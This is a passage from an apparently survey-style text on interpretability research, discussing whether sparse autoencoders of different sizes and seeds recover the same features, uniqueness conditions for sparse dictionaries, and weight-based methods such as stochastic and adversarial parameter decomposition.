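Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the variation between dictionaries is compatible with a fixed set of features underneath. They assume that a network's activations are sums of a few directions from one long list:

activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Here M is the number of features, each a is a direction, and each z is the nonnegative strength of a feature. At most K features are active on any input. No combination of up to 2K directions may come close to cancelling out, and every set of K features must occur at sufficiently varied strengths.

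Under these conditions, Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active features per input. Any dictionary with fewer than M features needs at least 2K active features on some inputs. The only dictionary with M features and K active per input is the original, and its members are the atomic features.

The coloured shapes don't contradict the theorem, even though the dictionary with nine latents needed only one per input instead of two. Merging features into one latent saves most when they occur together in fixed proportions, and the theorem assumes that they don't. If blue has a strength of 1 and square a strength of 0.5, for example, a latent that always adds the two equally needs a second latent to reproduce the activation. The theorem's ban on near-cancellation also excludes Dorrell's endlessly splitting dictionaries,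 because their neighbouring directions are almost the same.

"Atomic" here therefore describes any member of the most economical dictionary, whether or not its meaning has parts, which is not what Leask and colleagues meant by the word. "Einstein" could be atomic in the sense used here if the network gives it its own direction, even if other directions partly explain that direction.

### Which directions persist

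Nobody knows the true list of atoms for a real network, so Peng and colleagues derived predictions they could test without it. They prove that, with a suitable limit on active latents, an SAE too small to hold the whole list should still find the most common atoms, and a larger SAE should keep these and add rarer ones. Many directions in a small dictionary should therefore reappear in every larger one.

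They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million text embeddings from each of two models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. These models turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. They counted a direction as persistent if it had a partner in every larger dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. No two directions could share a partner.

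| Latents in the dictionary | Larger dictionaries to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) |
| 4,096 | 5 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) |
| 32,768 | 2 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) |

The share is lowest for the largest dictionary in the table, although its directions had to persist through only two comparisons. Part of this loss is unrelated to size, since two Gemini SAEs with 32,768 latents that differed only in their random seed shared just 54 per cent of their directions. In dictionaries with at least 16,384 latents, the more common features were much more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

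The smaller SAEs allowed 32 active latents per input and the largest allowed 128. When the smaller SAEs also allowed 128, the persistent share at 4,096 latents fell to 59 per cent for Gemini and 64 per cent for Nemotron. The effect is therefore weaker when the settings match, but it remains.

The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. For example, an SAE with room for only one latent about pets would learn "pet". With two latents, it would do best with "pet dog" and "pet cat", and with three it could learn "pet", "dog" and "cat".

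Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words starting with "a". The best latent in the Gemini SAE with 512 latents was active on 96 per cent of words starting with "ab" and 88 per cent of those starting with "ap". With 2,048 latents, the figures fell to 24 and 34 per cent, and both groups of words had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, the general latent covered 95 and 93 per cent, and the specific ones remained. But the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest. In this case, the strict limit on active latents seems to have caused the splitting more than dictionary size did.

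This may explain some of the conflict with Leask and colleagues. Their GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. If GPT-2 typically has more features active than that, Peng and colleagues would expect merging. Leask and colleagues' SAEs also had no L1 penalty, so Dorrell's proof doesn't apply to them directly. In the largest Gemini dictionary, they found 114,762 pairs in which one latent was a special case of another, such as "jazz" and "John Coltrane".

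### What persistence proves

SAEs of different sizes learn some matching directions. These matches aren't coincidences, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity near zero. A larger dictionary therefore keeps some general features instead of replacing them all with narrower ones.

Persistence doesn't prove that a direction is an atom. All the SAEs were trained on the same data with the same objective, so they may all merge two features that often occur together in similar proportions, and the merged direction would then persist. The similarity threshold of 0.7 is also low enough that a latent for "blue square" could count as the same direction as one for "blue", since their similarity is 0.71. Leask and colleagues used the same threshold to identify latents that repeat old information, and some of those latents turned out to be merged.

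The theorems can't close this gap because they prove that atoms persist, not that persistent directions are atoms. They also guarantee that an SAE recovers only the features that are much more common than those it has to leave out, and these may be a small share of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues didn't intervene on the embedding models to see whether the models use the persistent directions. They suggest testing the predictions next on other representations, such as the residual stream, where Leask and colleagues found their merged latents.

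### Two explanations from one dictionary

Even after a researcher has settled on one SAE, it may not give a unique explanation of an activation. Consider a dictionary with these four directions, all of length 1:

d₁ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), d₂ = (−0.6, 0, 0.8), d₃ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), d₄ = (0, −0.6, 0.8)

The activation (0, 0, 1.6) equals both d₁ + d₂ and d₃ + d₄. Both descriptions are exact, use two latents and have an L1 penalty of 2, so the SAE's objective doesn't favor either. If the first pair were labeled "science" and "German" and the second "fame" and "electricity", the same activation would have two unrelated explanations.

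The ambiguity is easy to miss because an encoder always returns a single list, but a different encoder trained for the same dictionary could return the other one. One possible way to choose between them is description length, the amount of information needed to state which latents are active and at what values. This criterion favours the explanation whose latents and values are more common.

Peng and colleagues' definition rules out this dictionary because its directions cancel (d₁ + d₂ − d₃ − d₄ = 0). But they accept that directions are still not strictly unique when one feature implies another. For example, "labrador" implies "dog", so part of the "dog" direction can move into or out of the "labrador" direction without changing which features are active. A trained SAE that contained two versions of "labrador" could describe the same dog in two ways.

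### Choosing a size for a purpose

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. They tested their GPT-2 SAEs on eight classification datasets, such as the sentiment of Amazon reviews, using only the best latent for each dataset. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with size, and the pattern differed between datasets. In another test, they removed a concept by switching off up to 50 latents and scored how well this left other concepts intact. Larger SAEs generally did worse on this test.

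In medical imaging, *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared SAEs with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. The smallest gave broad, partly mixed features. The largest split features and had many latents that never activated. The middle size was the best compromise for those scans, but the best size for a language model may differ.

A small dictionary is a reasonable first choice for broad categories, and a large one for rare or specific things. The number of active latents needs as much attention as the dictionary size, because too strict a limit on it causes features to merge at any size. Anyone who uses a latent as a detector should also test it on labelled examples and count the misses, because the inputs that activate it most strongly won't include exceptions like "short".

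The choice also holds only for similar data. Dorrell applied the GPT-2 SAE, which was trained on English web text, to other material. No pairs of latents broke the rule for optimal dictionaries on English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active so widely that it was active wherever a latent for words like "as" and "like" was.

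## Do repeated training runs find the same features?

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with the same size, settings and training data can learn different dictionaries if they start from different seeds, the numbers used to randomly generate their initial weights. Changing the seed doesn't change the language model under study, so if SAEs uncovered one fixed list of features, every seed should lead to the same list.

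### Comparing two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 4,071 in another, and researchers have to pair them up before comparing runs. They usually compute the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Another method, which needs less computation, pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share a neighbour. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two methods produced almost identical sets of matched latents.

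How researchers summarise the pairs matters more. Suppose three pairs have similarities of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.30. Their average is 0.67. The two dictionaries share two thirds of their latents at a threshold of 0.7, but only one third at 0.8. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable latents fell for every type of SAE they tested, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. A percentage of shared latents therefore means little without its threshold, but comparisons between methods depend less on the threshold chosen.

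Most studies count two latents as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. This threshold excludes almost all accidental matches. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any real correspondence. No latent then reached 0.7. In the unrotated dictionaries, matched latents were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. A latent's second-best match had almost no correlation with it.

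### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only the seed changed. They used a strict matching test. They paired latents once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Most pairs were either very similar or nearly unrelated, so the threshold mostly separates two distinct groups.

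Paulo and Belrose trained nine sparse autoencoders on Pythia with different random seeds. About 35 per cent of the latents in one autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report higher agreement, with an average similarity of 0.80 for SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. They argue that researchers should make consistency between runs a standard test of SAEs. They used no threshold, compared only decoder directions, and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries. Their result is compatible with the 42 per cent figure, although the two numbers could easily give opposite impressions of the same method.

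### Size, sparsity, architecture and layer

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Larger dictionaries do not always reduce overlap, however. Gerasimov and colleagues enlarged dictionaries from 16,384 to 65,536 latents and measured the share of latents that almost never reappeared under other seeds. This share fell from 22 to 9 per cent in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6 to 47 per cent in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

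Allowing more latents to be active at once reduces agreement between runs more consistently. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70m and called a latent stable if it had a match in each of two other runs. With 64 active latents per token, 64 per cent were stable, compared with 56 per cent at 128 and 3 per cent at 256. Most latents at 256 were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable.

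Results conflict on which SAE architecture learns more consistent features across training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, where 0.3 per cent of latents were unstable with the L1 penalty and about 10 per cent with TopK at a similar sparsity. But the L1 version explained only 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. Their L1 dictionaries contained many latents that were almost never active, which lowered the average consistency, so the conflict may partly depend on which latents are counted.

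Results also vary with layer depth. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was similar across the middle layers of Pythia and lower in the early layers and the last layer. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that instability fell steadily with depth, reaching 3 per cent at layer 10.

### Are the unshared latents meaningful?

Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent from text that activated it. They scored each description by how well the model could use it to tell which new examples would activate the latent. Latents that appeared under more seeds had better scores on average, but many that appeared under only one also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and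 Belrose conclude that any single run misses some interpretable features.

A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues makes this weaker evidence about the language model. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents reappeared under other seeds, yet many still had good descriptions. A good description shows that a latent responds to a recognisable pattern in text, and text has such patterns even if the model hasn't learned to use them.

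### Which latents reappear

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. They took one SAE and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its latents:

reappearance probability = number of other SAEs with a matching latent ÷ 95

They called a latent stable if the result was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About half the latents were stable, and 8 to 10 per cent were unstable. The average was about 0.75, so any two of these SAEs would share roughly three quarters of their latents by this measure. That is far more than Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, but these dictionaries were smaller and came from the residual stream instead of an MLP, and their latents had to match only in decoder direction.

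Unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. A typical unstable latent responded to words containing "cran", while a typical stable one responded to "no longer" and similar negations.

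Removing unstable latents from the SAE's output also damaged the reconstruction, and GPT-2's predictions from it, much less than removing stable ones. The researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity.

Lim and colleagues found that they could predict from a single run which latents would reappear in other runs. The best single predictor was crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated ones to be more stable because every run should have to find them. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions hold important concepts, which every run represents with many latents, while isolated latents more often arise by chance from the starting weights.

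### A fixed plane with movable axes

When a latent from one SAE does not reappear in the others, they may have missed the part of the activation it represents, or they may represent that part with different directions.

Activations might lie on a plane, like dots on a sheet of paper hanging at an angle in a room. If the dots form two lines that cross in the middle, an SAE does best with directions along those lines, because each dot then needs only one latent. If the dots fill the sheet evenly, no pair of perpendicular axes is better than another. One run might learn "north" and "east" and describe a dot as 3 north and 1 east. Another might learn "north-east" and "north-west" and describe the same dot as 2.8 north-east and 1.4 north-west. Both would also need the opposite directions to reach the rest of the sheet. The two runs learn different axes but find the same sheet angle, because a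 direction pointing out of the sheet wouldn't help describe any of the dots.

The axes in this example are 45 degrees apart, just close enough to count as matches under the usual threshold. The axes of two runs can be further apart in a larger subspace, so a comparison using this threshold can detect this kind of freedom there but miss it in a plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25, but the directions learned for them still spanned similar subspaces across runs.

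In GPT-2, the subspace spanned by one run's unstable latents also fitted the unstable latents of other runs about as well as its own. But this subspace is much larger than a plane. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents filled the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Even a randomly chosen subspace of 450 dimensions would contain, on average, 59 per cent of the squared length of any vector. The finding therefore shows that unstable latents come from a recurring region of the space, but not that they divide into small, well-defined planes. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that movable axes may not explain every unstable latent.

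Where the explanation does hold, the disagreement between runs is partly a matter of scale, because runs can find the same subspace but different directions within it. Swapping a whole plane has the same effect whichever axes are used to describe it, as with the two-dimensional subspace for "the repeated name". The data then identify the plane as a mediator but not any particular directions within it, so a researcher who reports a pair of axes adds a choice that the data don't support. Gerasimov and colleagues did not run such swaps, so it remains unknown whether GPT-2 uses any of the recurring subspaces as units.

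### When a sparse description is unique

The mathematics of this problem predates its use on language models. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) gave conditions under which sparse data have only one dictionary and one list of active latents for each input, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. Three requirements matter most for SAEs.

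A decomposition can be guaranteed unique only if few latents are active at once. If two different lists of k latents produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of up to 2k directions that adds up to zero. Uniqueness therefore requires every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent. Pythia-70m's activations have 512 dimensions, so at most 512 directions can be independent and k can't exceed 256. Lim and colleagues found almost no stable latents in that setting.

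Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, so directions that are active together must also be dissimilar for training runs to agree. If two directions have length 1 and cosine similarity c, raising one latent by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the reconstruction by a vector of squared length 2 − 2c. This is 2 for perpendicular directions but 0.1 for a similarity of 0.95, which can easily be smaller than the reconstruction error. Two SAEs could then divide the same activation between these latents quite differently.

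Finally, the latents must occur in enough different combinations. Suppose "thunder" and "lightning" always occur together and with equal strength. The data then contain only the sum of their directions, and any other two directions with the same sum fit equally well. If they still occur together but their strengths vary separately, the activations spread over part of a plane, and more than one pair of directions in that plane can fit them. Only inputs that contain thunder without lightning can determine the direction of "thunder".

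Song and colleagues adapted a uniqueness theorem to TopK SAEs. It guarantees a unique dictionary of n latents if the data contain a suitable set of k · C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. For 10 latents with 2 active, that is 4,050 examples. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number of examples has more than 360 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem can't guarantee a unique dictionary for any real SAE.

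### Why a simple encoder can miss the answer

Even when only one sparse description exists, an SAE may not find it, because the encoder scores each latent with a single weighted sum and doesn't adjust for what other latents already explain about the activation.

A dictionary for four dimensions might have one direction along each axis and a fifth, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), between them. Any four of these directions are independent, so a description with two latents is unique. The activation (2, 1, 0, 0) is 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second. An encoder that scores each latent by how far the activation extends in its direction gives the first 2, the second 1 and the fifth 1.5. If it keeps the top two, it picks the fifth instead of the second. A step-by-step search would choose the first direction and subtract its contribution, leaving (0, 1, 0, 0), which lies along the second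 direction, so it would choose that next.

Training can improve the encoder's weights, but *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that no encoder of this simple form can recover every sparse description that a better algorithm could. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap.

### Designs that aim for a unique answer

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proposes three changes to a TopK SAE:

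1. Latents may take negative values, so the dictionary doesn't need separate latents for a direction and its opposite.
2. A penalty discourages similarity between directions that are likely to be active together. Checking every possible combination would be impossible, so the penalty covers only those suggested by the encoder's highest scores.
3. The encoder works in five steps, each of which takes the previous result into account.

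The paper includes a proof that two SAEs with low reconstruction error learn nearly the same dictionary and activate nearly the same latents, if co-active directions are dissimilar enough and the data is varied enough. The researchers later formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from GPT-6 Astra. While formalising it, they found that their assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

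They then tested the changes on artificial data, on Pythia-160M and on the image model DINOv2. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average similarity between the dictionaries of two runs. The second, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the overlap between the latents the two runs activate on the same input.

| Design | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.61 and 0.11 | 0.81 and 0.40 | 0.84 and 0.52 |
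| With negative values | 0.94 and 0.49 | 0.87 and 0.63 | 0.86 and 0.52 |
| With negative values and penalty | 0.93 and 0.49 | 0.86 and 0.53 | 0.85 and 0.59 |
| With all three changes | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.80 and 0.38 | 0.81 and 0.36 |

On artificial data, the full design made the runs almost identical. Some of this gain came from the data itself, which the researchers generated with negative values that an ordinary TopK SAE can't represent without extra latents. On real activations, the full design reconstructed better than ordinary TopK but was less stable, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of training it. Allowing negative values gave the most similar dictionaries in both real models but slightly worse reconstruction.

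The Pythia results also show that similar dictionaries can activate different latents. With ordinary TopK, the directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between active latents was only 0.40. Replacing the encoder with a step-by-step search lowered the overlap to 0.35, so the amortisation gap is probably not the main obstacle in real models.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, made a simpler change that also helped. They fixed the inner product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction at 1 to keep the two aligned. In Gemma-2 2B, this made both TopK and L1 SAEs more similar across seeds and nearly eliminated latents that never activate.

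### Agreement can come from a shared bias

A feature that appears across seeds doesn't depend on the seed, but it may depend on something else the runs share. For example, the archetypal SAE is a 2025 design that restricts each direction to a weighted average of typical activations. Its inventors reported unusually stable dictionaries, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026) pointed out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every run had started from the same dictionary. On Pythia-160M, the average distance between two runs (1 minus the similarity) was 0.17 for archetypal SAEs and 0.20 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. Giving the ordinary SAEs a shared starting dictionary reduced their distance to 0.11. In a separate test with random starts for both designs, the archetypal runs converged more slowly.

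The similarity measure can also produce agreement. If all activations share a large average, directions near that average look alike whatever else they represent. Brzozowski and Chung computed typical activations for Pythia and found a mean similarity of 0.36 among them, which fell to almost zero once they subtracted the average. Public SAEs can also share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the GemmaScope collection had the same seed, which may explain some of the matches between its dictionaries.

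Like SAEs of different sizes, runs with different seeds share a training objective, so they may all absorb "starts with S" into a latent for "short". The L1 penalty encourages this absorption, so the high stability of L1 SAEs is poor evidence that they have found the model's own features.

### Unstable latents can still be useful

Not every unstable latent is noise. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. Each run contained an accurate copy of the true features, with an average similarity of 0.95 between those features and the best-matching latents. Two runs, however, had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because the comparison with the true features used only the best 80 latents, while the comparison between runs used all 160.

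Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable directions can help in a real model too. They pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear in other runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. During that training, however, some latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions improve reconstruction.

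Two different dictionaries can thus both be good tools, much as two circuits that share few connections could both do the Mary and John task. A latent from one run that accurately detects Supreme Court citations on labelled examples is a good detector even if no other run finds it. The seed matters when a researcher claims that the latent is one of the model's own units, or that a concept missing from the dictionary is missing from the model.

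## Do decompositions of the weights give a unique answer?

An SAE divides activations, which change with every input, and the result depends partly on its random seed. The network's own weights are fixed and contain everything it has learned. Some researchers therefore divide the weights, hoping to find parts that reflect the network rather than the tool. Their methods avoid some of the faults of SAEs, but when they compared runs with different seeds on a small language model, the runs agreed with each other less than those of a standard activation-based method did.

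### What activation features leave out

SAE features can split as the dictionary grows. A feature also identifies only the information at one place in the network, not the weights that produced it or use it later.

Researchers can try to calculate the connection between an earlier feature and a later one from the weights between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that this is unreliable because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose an early layer writes "dog" along (1, 0) and a later layer reads "Paris" along (0.6, 0.8). The calculated connection is 0.6, even if the network's computations about Paris don't depend on dogs.

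Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing a network's weights directly into parameter components. Each component is a list of numbers with one entry for every weight in the network. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, they argue that one component captures this fact. Subtracting that component from the weights would remove the fact and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

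### Three requirements and a tie

The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple. The first requirement alone allows infinitely many answers. In the linear two-neuron network, where h1 = a + b and h2 = a − b, the weights form the matrix (1, 1; 1, −1), with a semicolon between the rows. We can divide it by neuron or by input:

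by neuron: (1, 1; 1, −1) = (1, 1; 0, 0) + (0, 0; 1, −1)

by input: (1, 1; 1, −1) = (1, 0; 1, 0) + (0, 1; 0, −1)

All four pieces have rank one, so each computes a single weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it along a single direction. No piece can be simpler without being zero. The same freedom exists in any weight matrix. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) shows that if a matrix is the product of two others, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged.

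The second requirement favours the division by input. On the input (1, 0), the network needs both neuron pieces but only one input piece. Over the four possible inputs, it needs neuron pieces five times in total and input pieces four times.

A less obvious division does better than either:

(1, 1; 1, −1) = (0.5, 1.5; 0, 0) + (0.5, −0.5; 1, −1)

The first piece produces the whole output, a + 3b. The second changes both neurons, but its effects on the output always cancel. The network therefore needs one piece on three of the inputs and none on (0, 0), for a total of three. If we change the first piece to (0.4, 1.2; −0.2, −0.6) and adjust the second to match, the total is still three, and infinitely many other pairs give the same total. The pairs differ only in what they write to the hidden neurons, and these differences don't affect the output. A language model has non-linear layers and thousands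 of outputs, which should make such ties less likely, but the three requirements don't exclude them.

### Counting the length of a description

Braun and colleagues derive their requirements from the principle of minimum description length, under which the best description of the data is the shortest. The description is shorter when the network needs fewer pieces and when each piece is simpler. Suppose a researcher has divided a 768-by-768 matrix into 1,024 rank-one pieces, and the network needs three of them on some input. Identifying one piece out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so identifying three takes 30. Each piece consists of 768 numbers for the direction it reads and 768 for the direction it writes, so three pieces contain 4,608 numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix.

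This principle selects an answer only after the researcher has decided how much each part of the description costs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use it to group small pieces into larger components. They minimise the sum, over all components, of

times needed × (log₂ k + α × rank)

Here k is the number of components, and α is the penalty per unit of rank. Suppose k is 1,024 and the network needs each of two rank-one pieces on 100 tokens, 80 of which are the same. The total penalty is 200 × (10 + α) if the pieces stay separate. Merging them gives a rank-two component that the network needs on 120 tokens, with a total penalty of about 120 × (10 + 2α), which is lower if α is below 20. The same network therefore has one mechanism here at α = 10 and two at α = 30, and the weights don't determine α.

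Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that a short description of the weights isn't necessarily a short description of the computation, which is what they want to understand. They have no general measure of how simple a computation is.

### From toy models to a small language model

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the original method of Braun and colleagues, runs the network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network again, using the sum of only the components with the largest contributions as its weights, and trains those components so that the second run reproduces the original output. Other loss terms push all the components to add up to the original weights and each component to have low rank.

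Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. The first compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions than there are features, then rebuilds the list. The second computes more functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads such functions over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms with small errors, but Apollo Research, where they worked, acknowledged that this took a lot of tuning and that some components still mixed mechanisms.

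The method was also expensive, because every component was as large as the network, and the researcher had to guess how many components an input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They divided each matrix into rank-one pieces and trained a small additional network to predict each piece's importance, g, on each input. During training they multiplied every piece by

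g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. A piece with an importance of 0 can take any strength, and the output is supposed to stay the same whatever strength it takes. A penalty keeps the importances low, so a piece should get a high value only if removing it would change the output. This version recovered the mechanisms of all three toy networks and of two harder ones that had defeated the earlier method.

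In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to attention. They trained a two-layer transformer on a copying task that requires an induction head, whose two-step circuit is known. The decomposition found one piece in each of five attention matrices and eleven in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. They also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active pieces, and removing the ones specific to an athlete's name made the model much less likely to name his sport.

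In May 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published work by Bushnaq and colleagues that used adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to decompose an entire language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces. About 10,000 of these were ever important, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position.

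A rank-one piece can still combine unrelated jobs, because two pieces that write along the same direction have a rank-one sum even if they read from different directions. VPD therefore adds a penalty on pieces that are important on many tokens. The total penalty is slightly lower for two pieces that are each important on a quarter of tokens than for one that is important on half of them.

The table gives the model's loss with different pieces switched on. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

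| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces together are nearly the original model, but the pieces counted as important on each input don't fully account for its performance.

### Why random removal is too easy a test

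The other change in VPD is that an adversarial optimiser chooses how strongly to remove each unimportant piece, instead of the strengths being random. Suppose a decomposition marks 100 pieces as unimportant on some input. Fifty of them raise a logit by 0.1 each, and fifty lower it by 0.1 each. Removing all of them leaves the logit unchanged. Removing each by a random amount typically shifts the logit by about 0.3, because most of the effects cancel. An adversarial optimiser can remove only the fifty that lower the logit, which raises it by 5.

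Testing many combinations also rules out a decomposition that works as a lookup table. Such a decomposition could have one component for each training text, built to produce the right output on that text alone, plus one that makes the components sum to the network's weights. If the test switches off everything except the matching component, the decomposition passes, although it contains nothing about how the network works. It fails when the test leaves other components on too, because they add unrelated outputs. For the same reason, VPD does little to favor splitting a general mechanism into narrow ones.

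Given enough samples, random removal should also catch such faults, but training uses few samples. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, they could still find removals of supposedly unimportant pieces that made the output worse than random guessing.

VPD is only partly robust. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps, by which point the output had almost nothing to do with the original. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a network with overlapping features has many circuits that each add a little noise, and an adversary can make this noise add up, as in the example with 100 pieces. To limit this, their evaluation makes the adversary use the same removals on every text in a batch. But they have no principled way to decide how much robustness is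 enough.

The strength of the test affects the explanation. In one example, the model had to close the angle bracket in "< u, v >". A circuit of 14 pieces predicted the bracket correctly when the researchers switched off everything else, but failed completely under adversarial removal. For the similar prediction just after "u", they used adversarial removal to find a circuit, which had 162 pieces.

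### Weights and activations in the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on their model. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents at a time. With each method's usual training, VPD increased the model's loss less than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' latents, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

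Transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each layer's output, while VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output as well, some did better than VPD. With each transcoder receiving the original model's activations, they raised the loss by as little as 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD at a similar sparsity. But the same kind of transcoder raised the loss by about 3 when it received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. The transcoders had apparently learned to depend on their training conditions as well as to imitate the MLPs.

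A transcoder is a new function that approximates an MLP, while a VPD piece is part of the MLP's own weights. The comparison covers the two methods' overall performance but doesn't test whether a particular latent corresponds to a particular piece, so it doesn't show that the methods disagree about what the model computes.

The tension with explanations based on attention heads is clearer. In this model, head 1 of layer 1 attends mostly to the previous token, so a researcher working with heads would call it the previous-token head. VPD attributes this behaviour to one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix that both extend across several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. The pieces don't nest inside the heads, or the heads inside the pieces, much as the division by input cuts across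 the neurons in the toy network. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the claim that head 1 alone produces the behaviour is wrong.

### Larger models

Later results give reason to doubt the claim, made in an announcement of the VPD work narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models. They showed a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The language model was right 37 per cent of the time for GPT-2 small, 20 per cent for Gemma-2 2B and 22 per cent for Qwen-3 8B.

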